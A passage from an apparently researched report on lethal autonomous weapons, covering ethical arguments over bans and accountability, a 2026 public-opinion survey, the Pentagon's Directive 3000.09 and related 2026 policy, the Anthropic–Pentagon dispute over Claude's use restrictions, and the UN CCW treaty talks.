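Supporters who appeal to dignity also have to say how much it matters compared with saving lives. Suppose that soldiers would kill 100 civilians in clearing a city and autonomous weapons would kill 50. Keeping the ban would then mean accepting 50 more deaths for the sake of dignity. A supporter who would drop the ban in that case is relying on the belief that machines make more mistakes, rather than on dignity.

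The objection may also apply to weapons that aren't lethal. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for any process that reduces people to data and then uses the data in ways that harm them. A drone that sprayed pepper gel at whoever matched a pattern would fit that description, although this would be a much smaller wrong than killing them.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

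In 2007 Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone. Blaming the programmer seems unfair if the programmer warned the army that the weapon might choose badly. The commander did not choose the victim and could not have predicted the choice. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons was wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for the deaths.

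Sharkey adds the manufacturer and the politicians who approved the weapon to the list of those who might be responsible. With so many on the list, each can blame another or claim that somebody tampered with the machine.

Military lawyers can answer that the commander is responsible, as he is for any other weapon. If he launches a drone without good reason to think it will spare civilians, he has broken the law himself. Hepworth and colleagues argue similarly that human decisions always lead up to the use of an autonomous weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, think critics put too much weight on trials. They say prosecution is only one way to enforce the laws of war, and insisting on it might block machines that would save civilians.

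This answers Sparrow's argument in cases where someone was careless. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, people reportedly sent the drone to a city petrol station in daytime. A court could ask why they did so without having to understand the drone's software.

Blame is harder to assign when everyone was careful. Suppose the depot's drone passed every test, and the commander used it only at night inside a marked zone. A repairman enters the zone after lightning has confused the camera, and the drone kills him. Several people's actions contributed to his death, but none of them did anything blameworthy. The doctrine of command responsibility, under which officers answer for crimes they failed to prevent, also fits poorly, because it normally requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one.

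Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as when a shell has a hidden fault. Autonomous weapons might make such deaths much more common, because a designer can always say that nobody foresaw the situation. But governments could reduce the problem without a ban by making it an offence to launch a weapon without understanding what will trigger it, which is close to what Moyes proposes. They could also promise to help victims regardless of who is at fault. Matthew Breay Bolton, another member of ICRAC, has called for negotiators to consider such a promise, since treaties on other weapons have included help for victims for almost three decades. Sparrow's argument is therefore a better reason for strict rules than for a complete ban.

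### Cheap weapons and faster wars

Altmann worries more about what happens when many countries own these weapons than about any single death. He and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that autonomous weapons would spread easily, start an arms race and make accidental wars more likely.

Few rules limit the spread of autonomous weapons. Sharkey notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among exporting countries, restricts drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A quadcopter with a small bomb is far below that limit. Its software can be copied for free, and an attacker who no longer needs a pilot for every drone could launch hundreds at once.

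REDOWL, an American system that Sharkey described to the Lords committee, shows how accidents could escalate. It located a sniper by the sound of his shot and could immediately turn to fire back. Ricochets caused it to make errors, and it might also have fired on a friendly soldier who was shooting at the sniper. According to Sharkey, that is why the military never deployed it. If two such guns faced each other across a tense border, the echo of a hunter's shot off a rock could cause one to fire across the line, and the other could detect that shot and fire back. Soldiers on both sides could be dead within seconds, before any officer could intervene.

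A government may also start a war more readily if its own soldiers will stay at home. This worry and much of the worry about low prices also apply to piloted drones, but autonomy adds speed and removes the need for pilots.

The main reply is that strong weapons prevent wars. A small country that could send thousands of autonomous drones against an invader might never be invaded, even if it had too few soldiers to defend its border. Its threat would also be more believable because jamming could not stop the drones. This is a serious argument for countries like Taiwan or Finland, which would be worse off under a ban that only peaceful countries obeyed.

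But a weapon deters only if the enemy knows what will set it off and expects to be safe otherwise. A gun that fires at false signals gives the enemy a reason to destroy it first. Much of the deterrence could come from weapons that the campaigners would allow, such as interceptors and drones that attack tanks, because an invader would not get far without tanks, trucks or aircraft.

Neither side has much direct evidence, because no two armies have yet fought each other with large numbers of fully autonomous weapons. Both sides therefore rely on analogies with earlier weapons.

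### Would a ban work?

Sharkey uses "evitability" to mean that autonomous warfare can be avoided. His main evidence in 2012 was the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Coalitions of campaign groups had pushed for both, and more than a hundred countries had joined each. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but Sharkey saw little substantial use of either weapon afterwards. In 1995 countries also banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. They did so under the UN convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons.

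The treaties on mines and cluster munitions look weaker today. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all fear a Russian attack, moved to leave the mine treaty. The treaties have been least effective where a large war made the weapons valuable, though they probably still prevent many injuries elsewhere.

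Sharkey had foreseen this problem, asking what would stop a country losing a war from copying an enemy's autonomous weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, and he thought governments would use the excuse of survival far sooner for robots. He also warned that arming a robot was a simple step once the rest of the technology existed, and he repeated the warning when he made his 2019 prediction.

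Desperate governments are the hardest to restrain, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose a government gains *G* by secretly breaking a ban and loses *L* if it is caught, which happens with probability *q*. If it considers nothing else, it will cheat when *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 50, both invented numbers, it will cheat when the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. If it is about to lose a war, *G* may rise to 100, and then it will cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

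Cheating would also be easy to hide, because the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one may be a software setting, but widespread cheating would be harder to hide. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of leaving a wreck whose computer contains proof that the drone chose its own target, the chance that investigators have proof would be about 10 percent after 10 attacks and over 99 percent after 500. A ban might therefore discourage a government from making such weapons a normal part of its army, even if it failed to stop a few secret attacks.

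There is a little evidence for this from Ukraine. Kokhanovskyy says the defence ministry's ban prevented wider use of the "Terminator" drones. If that is right, the ban restrained an army fighting for its country's survival, though it did not prevent the trial near Bakhmut or, apparently, the later tests in Crimea.

Lord Hamilton, a member of the Lords committee, asked Moyes whether he would still ban automatic guns on the southern side of the Korean border if North Korea built the same ones. Moyes said he would. He admitted that such guns would be useful, but said that anti-personnel mines are useful too, and that both leave civilians to keep themselves out of the danger zone. His answer is consistent, but it will not satisfy a general who expects an attack. A ban would be easier to defend to that general if, like the coalition's, it let him use automatic weapons against the attacker's vehicles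 and missiles.

### What the public thinks

Campaigners often say that the public agrees with them. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested a similar claim with a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Ipsos polled them online between late January and early March 2026. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

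People rated six military uses of artificial intelligence from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three of the uses, such as finding supply routes in satellite pictures, did not involve lethal force. The most extreme of the other three was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". People also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The table gives the average answers.

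| Country | Satellite pictures | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide about life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
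| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, which supports the campaigners. But its average rating fell below 4, the scale's midpoint, only in the United Kingdom. Many people must have agreed that machines should never decide about life and death, yet rated a machine that does so fairly favourably. They may have pictured it shooting at missiles or empty vehicles, or they may hold the principle less firmly than their answers suggest.

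Across all six uses, support was most strongly associated with belief in the benefits of artificial intelligence. People one standard deviation above the average on this measure (higher than roughly five people in six) rated the uses 0.63 points higher, with other attitudes held equal. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference to the overall rating. For the autonomous system alone, it was associated with a rating 0.17 points lower, while belief in the benefits was associated with a rating 0.74 points higher. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in artificial intelligence were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology before its enemies do, but a single survey cannot show causes.

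The survey is only a rough test of support for a ban. It did not ask about a treaty, and its question about the autonomous system described a defensive weapon and did not mention civilians. The researchers expect that moral opposition to autonomous killing would have influenced the answers more if the question had described an attacking weapon. They surveyed nobody in Ukraine, Russia or Israel. The share of people who felt unable to judge any of the six uses ranged from about 7 percent in China to 28 percent in France. Those people tended to oppose autonomous killing more strongly, so the averages in the table may make the public look more favourable than it is.

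## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

American forces have had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out what Pentagon officials must check before the armed forces develop or use an autonomous weapon. It does not ban such weapons or require a human in the loop, though it is commonly believed to. In June 2026 the White House ordered a new version of the directive. By then the Pentagon was in court with the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, which had refused to let its software be used in autonomous weapons.

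### From 2012 to 2023

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first version of the rules, dated 21 November 2012. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) covers the first major update, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, approved the update. According to Edwards (2023), she said it would help the United States lead in safety as well as in developing and deploying new systems.

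The directive grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the new text added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Experts told the publication that the additions made an obscure process easier to follow. Human Rights Watch also found no radical change and called the directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers.

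The directive aims to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to hit. The goal is to lower this risk to "acceptable levels" while forces still achieve their missions, and the directive states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. American border guards work for the Department of Homeland Security, so the directive would not stop them from using an armed drone of the kind Sharkey warned about. It also excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover drones like Roborder's or target-listing software like Lavender, even if the American military used them.

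### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule in the US Department of Defense directive is that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require anyone to approve each shot.

A commander can exercise this judgment before an attack begins. Suppose he studies a valley, confirms that civilians have left, and sends a drone to destroy any enemy tank it finds there in the next 20 minutes. Nobody approves the individual strikes. Officials could still decide that his choice of place, time and type of target was enough human judgment for that weapon, but reach a different decision about a drone sent to find and attack people in a town.

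This flexibility is useful because a rule requiring approval for every shot would prevent a ship's guns from firing at a dozen missiles at once. But outsiders have little way to test whether a level of judgment is "appropriate." If the Pentagon approved a drone that picked out people in a crowded street, critics could call the level of judgment inappropriate, but they could not point to a provision of the directive that the approval violated. "Meaningful human control" is also vague, but the usual definitions at least specify what the operator must know and be able to do.

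The directive also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

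### Which weapons need senior review

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

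In the first review, the officials would check whether the design of a weapon like the fuel depot's armed drone allowed for human judgment, limited attacks in time and area, and accounted for the danger to people who were not targets. They would also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second review, they would check whether the drone had worked in realistic tests, including against an enemy's countermeasures, and whether its operators understood its limits. Engineers would have to show that they could reprogram it quickly if it behaved unexpectedly.

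Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as drones with target lock.
2. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against objects such as missiles, when an attack comes very fast or in large numbers.
3. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that disables drones.

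The table applies these rules to some examples, on a plain reading of the text.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that chases a truck its pilot has marked | No | The operator selected the target |
| A gun that shoots down rockets aimed at the depot while a guard can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence against objects |
| The same gun, if the guard cannot stop it | Yes | Nobody supervises it |
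| A drone that searches a valley for enemy tanks and attacks them | Yes | It is attacking, not defending a base or vehicle |
| A gun that fires at a man by the fence unless a guard stops it | Yes | The target is a person |
| A drone that chooses which people to spray with pepper gel | Yes | The exemption for non-lethal force covers only objects |

The directive is therefore stricter about weapons that target people than about those that target objects, but only in requiring more paperwork and approval from more senior officials. If those officials approve a gun that fires at people without a human decision, the armed forces may use it.

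The first exemption requires the operator to control the decision to select a target, but software may propose the target, and the text sets no minimum time for the operator's decision. A drone might therefore count as semi-autonomous, and avoid the senior review, even if its software proposed a man as the target and its operator approved the attack after a glance. Sharkey now rejects this arrangement, which is level 3 on his scale.

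A software update can end a weapon's exemption from the reviews. If engineers added a mode that let the truck-chasing drone find its own trucks, the drone would need both reviews before units could use that mode. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause covers only the reviews, so the rule on human judgment and the law of war would still apply.

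Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. The armed forces may have built nothing that needed review, relied on exemptions, or kept the reviews secret. The reviewing officials' advisers all work for the federal government or serve in the armed forces, and the directive does not require anyone to publish a decision.

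### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon did not release it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and described it in a June report, which NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions. It predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

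If "actions" includes strikes, the first change would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. Patriot crews had that role in automatic mode, and their monitoring did not prevent the loss of the two allied aircraft in 2003. But "actions" could also cover milder steps, such as sending a surveillance drone to look at a building again. The passage on "completely autonomous systems" is harder to interpret as mild, although "may require" is a prediction, not an order to buy such systems.

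The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It says that "serious moral and legal dilemmas" call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. New material on reducing harm to civilians appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revisions came from a process lasting several years, and it is unclear whether they reflect the war with Iran.

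Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's artificial intelligence does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This statement describes the present, so it does not contradict a chapter about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the weapons American forces already have. Patriot can fire without an operator's approval, and the directive exempts many supervised defences from senior review. The official may not have counted such systems as artificial intelligence, or a shot at an incoming missile as a critical decision. In either case, the statement covers less than most listeners would assume, and the directive does not contain the same requirement.

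### The June memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year after that.

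It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Reports between October and December on its plans for autonomous warfare do not mention a new version. This is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because those reports are mostly about organization and buying, and the Pentagon had approved the targeting doctrine two months before anyone reported it. The 2023 text is still the best available guide to the rules, but it may no longer be in force.

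The memorandum gives some indication of what an update would contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and requires artificial intelligence to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A weapon could meet that definition if an operator could monitor and stop it, even if the operator approved none of its attacks. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but the Pentagon could keep the phrase in the directive and still follow the president's order.

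In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Broadband Breakfast, gives more weight to the memorandum's acknowledgement that autonomous weapons need oversight. It also quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, who said that troops "have to be very careful" about using artificial intelligence in "the delivery of lethality".

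Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) appeared on the legal website Just Security while the Pentagon was supposed to be rewriting the directive. Tan argues that the push to put artificial intelligence into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. He favours updating the Pentagon's existing definitions over replacing them.

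That seems sensible. The directive already separates a weapon whose operator selects the target from one that selects its own, and most of the difficult cases depend on what "select" means. An update could state that an operator has selected a target only if he has seen enough evidence, and had enough time, to be able to reject it. A drone whose operator accepted whatever its software proposed would then count as autonomous and need senior review. The directive could also say which actions software may start under human monitoring, so that officers would not have to guess whether the doctrine's phrase includes killing.

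Clearer definitions would prevent the Pentagon from calling a drone semi-autonomous to avoid debating its approval. They would not settle how much autonomy to allow, because two officials could agree that a drone selects its own targets and still disagree about whether to approve it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted a new four-star command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. A team called Project Agincourt is planning it, under Owen West, who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a one-page memo from the two men dated 30 November. It sets these dates:

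- By 4 December 2026, the project sends guidance to the armed forces and directs them on careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, it consults Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and to act in some ways like a separate military service.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command begins initial operations.

According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create a new command of this kind under an existing statute if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. Vincent writes that such a command requires authorization in law, but the National Law Review account is more specific and probably right. The Senate would still have to confirm a four-star commander, and the special budget and buying powers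 Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorize a similar command with more limited buying powers, but the House had no matching provision. The November memo says that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The Pentagon uses "autonomous" much more loosely in the command's name than in its own directive, so the command's work is not limited to weapons that choose their own targets. The memo describes the mission as building affordable "unmanned capabilities" quickly and in large numbers, which would include piloted drones. The Army's plans under the project include uncrewed supply boats as well as "autonomous fires".

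Even so, the command could put pressure on the review process. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October in which West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. Competitions and exercises fit the directive, which allows testing before the second review. But the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, so an autonomous weapon that needs senior review should pass it before its first battle. If units try out new software every few weeks, someone will have to decide each time whether it differs enough from the approved version to need another review, and an organization whose purpose is speed will be tempted to decide that it doesn't.

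### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that answers questions, writes software and analyses documents. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

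Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It accepted many other military uses, including weapons development and offensive cyber operations, as the conservative site RedState reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

The wording "all lawful uses" mattered so much because the directive lets the Pentagon build autonomous weapons after a review. The phrase could therefore include those weapons, and only a term in the contract would prevent Claude from being used in them. If American policy banned autonomous weapons, the phrase might have excluded them.

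Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military must make operational decisions and describes his two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. Hegseth held that the company must permit any lawful use. Defence officials also questioned whether they could depend on Claude in an operation after Anthropic raised concerns about its use in a sensitive mission abroad. According to media reports that the company filed in court, that mission was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

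Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

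The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She wrote that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticizing it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

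On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026), but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. The majority thought the California ruling could also stand because the law in that case refers to an "adversary", which implies hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law described.

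Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending then, and the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

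Both sides worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would choose the wrong targets if the military let it choose them, while the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since troops who have planned around a tool may be in danger if it stops working. But a limit that the supplier states in advance is easier to plan around than a hidden fault, and the department could have bought from another supplier. The June memorandum went further and instructed agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on.

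Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful. Even if Anthropic ultimately wins, the Pentagon can use other suppliers' artificial intelligence in these weapons. Ukraine's cheap target-lock modules let a drone pick out a truck without a model like Claude.

### Speed, rivals and the critics' answer

The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum both rely on the argument that the United States must be ready to let machines act without human approval because other countries are building machines that do. Since machines act faster than people, the argument goes, an army that waits for approval will lose to them. The memorandum adds that rivals already use such technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

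Removing human approval speeds up an attack by a larger proportion when the other steps are short. Suppose analysts need an hour to find an enemy truck, a drone needs 10 minutes to reach it, and an officer spends 2 minutes checking the target. Removing the check saves less than 3 percent of the time. If software finds the truck in 1 minute and a missile reaches it 1 minute after launch, the same check takes up half of the total. According to the doctrine, artificial intelligence will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. If so, human approval will take up a growing share of that time even if officers work as fast as they do now.

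A two-minute delay may be fatal when missiles are approaching a ship, and the directive already exempts supervised defences against such attacks from senior review. The same delay matters much less in an attack on a parked truck, which will usually still be there. The need for speed therefore justifies autonomy mainly in defence against fast weapons, and is a much weaker reason to let software choose people to attack.

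The point about rivals is more difficult. The table scores four policies for the United States using invented numbers. Higher scores are better. The losses come from the machines' mistakes, such as shooting down friendly aircraft or starting a fight by accident.

| American policy | If the rival keeps human approval | If the rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human approval | 7 | 1 |
| Remove it, with no costly mistakes | 8 | 5 |
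| Remove it, with mistakes that cost 2 points | 6 | 3 |
| Remove it, with mistakes that cost 5 points | 3 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, the United States does better by removing human approval if the machines make no mistakes that lose it points, and by keeping approval if mistakes lose it 5 points. If mistakes lose it 2 points, it should do the same as its rival. Two countries in that position could each score 7 by keeping approval, but they may both remove it and score 3 because neither trusts the other.

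The argument from rivals therefore needs evidence about how often the machines fail and what rivals are doing. The evidence on Russia is limited. Specialists have found Russian drones that seem built to pick their own targets, but nobody has shown that Russia relies on them. The public text of the memorandum names no country and gives no examples. If a government fears an arms race and overestimates its rival's progress, it could start one.

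Critics answer that the United States is helping to create the pressure it complains about. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, lists the United States among ten countries, including Russia, China and Israel, that are investing heavily in these weapons while resisting a new treaty. Each country can cite the others to justify doing the same. The clinic also thinks the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop, because it gives officials a procedure for approving them.

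Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly reply that its rivals would not stop if it did. Russia's interest in such drones has obvious causes unrelated to an American directive, such as jamming in Ukraine. But this is a reason to seek limits that each country can check. Defenders can also fairly say that a published review process is better than none, though that is a reason to keep the reviews demanding.

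Rivals' progress is also a poor reason to weaken the directive, because the directive already lets the Pentagon build any lawful autonomous weapon that senior officials approve, and skip their review in an emergency. If the process is too slow, the Pentagon could hire more testers and reviewers. Lowering the standards would also get weapons to troops sooner, but some of those weapons would fail in ways that testing would have revealed.

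## The United Nations talks on a treaty, to November 2026

The Pentagon can change its directive at any time, and other countries don't have to follow it. A treaty would be harder to change and could also bind rivals. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years, but did not commit to a binding result.

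### Protocols and consensus

Most of the convention's rules about weapons are in its protocols, each of which covers a particular kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the countries that accept it. If the parties ever wrote one on autonomous weapons, Russia or the United States could let it pass and then decline to join.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, says any deal is therefore likely to reflect the lowest common denominator. If each party independently blocked only one proposal in 100, the chance that none of them would block a given proposal would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. In practice, the same few countries tend to object. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names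 India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty.

But consensus also keeps the countries that make these weapons in the talks, because they know that the others cannot outvote them. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia called the CCW "the best possible platform" for the subject and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to the work.

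### The talks since 2014

The parties reached their 2026 decisions in these steps:

- **2014 to 2016:** Experts met three times, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.
- **2016:** The convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, to continue the work.
- **2019:** The parties accepted guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for the use of these weapons.
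- **December 2021:** The Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Russia, the United States and others were opposed, as Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports, and the expert group carried on without a concrete goal.
- **2023:** The parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".
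- **September 2026:** The group adopted those elements.

The 2023 wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft, because they could argue about what the rules should be without first deciding whether they would be legally binding. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and many informal ones.

Support for a treaty grew during that time. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are 55 percent of the parties, enough to win a simple majority vote but not for consensus.

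### What the September elements define

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, dates the adoption to 4 September, but Human Rights Watch writes that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Both are probably right, because on the 4th he asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing the official date.

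The elements depend on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. A draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined it as weapons and other technology joined into one system that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention. The adopted definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers only systems capable of killing. ICRC (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it.

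Before the group adopted the definition, in den Bosch said for the record that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A government therefore could not take a weapon out of the definition by calling it defensive. Read literally, the definition would even cover a Patriot battery whose crew was approving every shot, because the battery can also fire by itself. This breadth does little harm because the elements do not ban everything they define.

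In den Bosch also explained that the people planning or carrying out an attack count as having chosen the target if they have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction. The definition would cover a drone sent to hunt for any tank in a valley, but normally not a drone with target lock.

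### What they prohibit and restrict

The elements take what diplomats call a *two-tier approach*, which means prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

The first tier concerns weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It adds little, because existing law already bars armies from using such weapons. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye, whose company STM makes the Kargu-2, insisted that every "must" in the text reflects obligations countries already have, that the text creates no new ones, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

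The second tier matters more. In den Bosch's summary for the September meeting lists these requirements:

1. People must exercise control and judgment over the weapon, so that its use complies with the law that applies in armed conflict.
2. Governments must take measures to reduce risks at various stages of the weapon's life.
3. It must be possible to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.
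4. Governments must take measures to ensure responsibility and accountability.

The first requirement uses the phrase "control and human judgment", a compromise between the campaigners' "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" before both nouns. Greece also preferred an earlier wording, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. The phrase omits the campaigners' word "meaningful". A discussion held alongside the talks, listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, had the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

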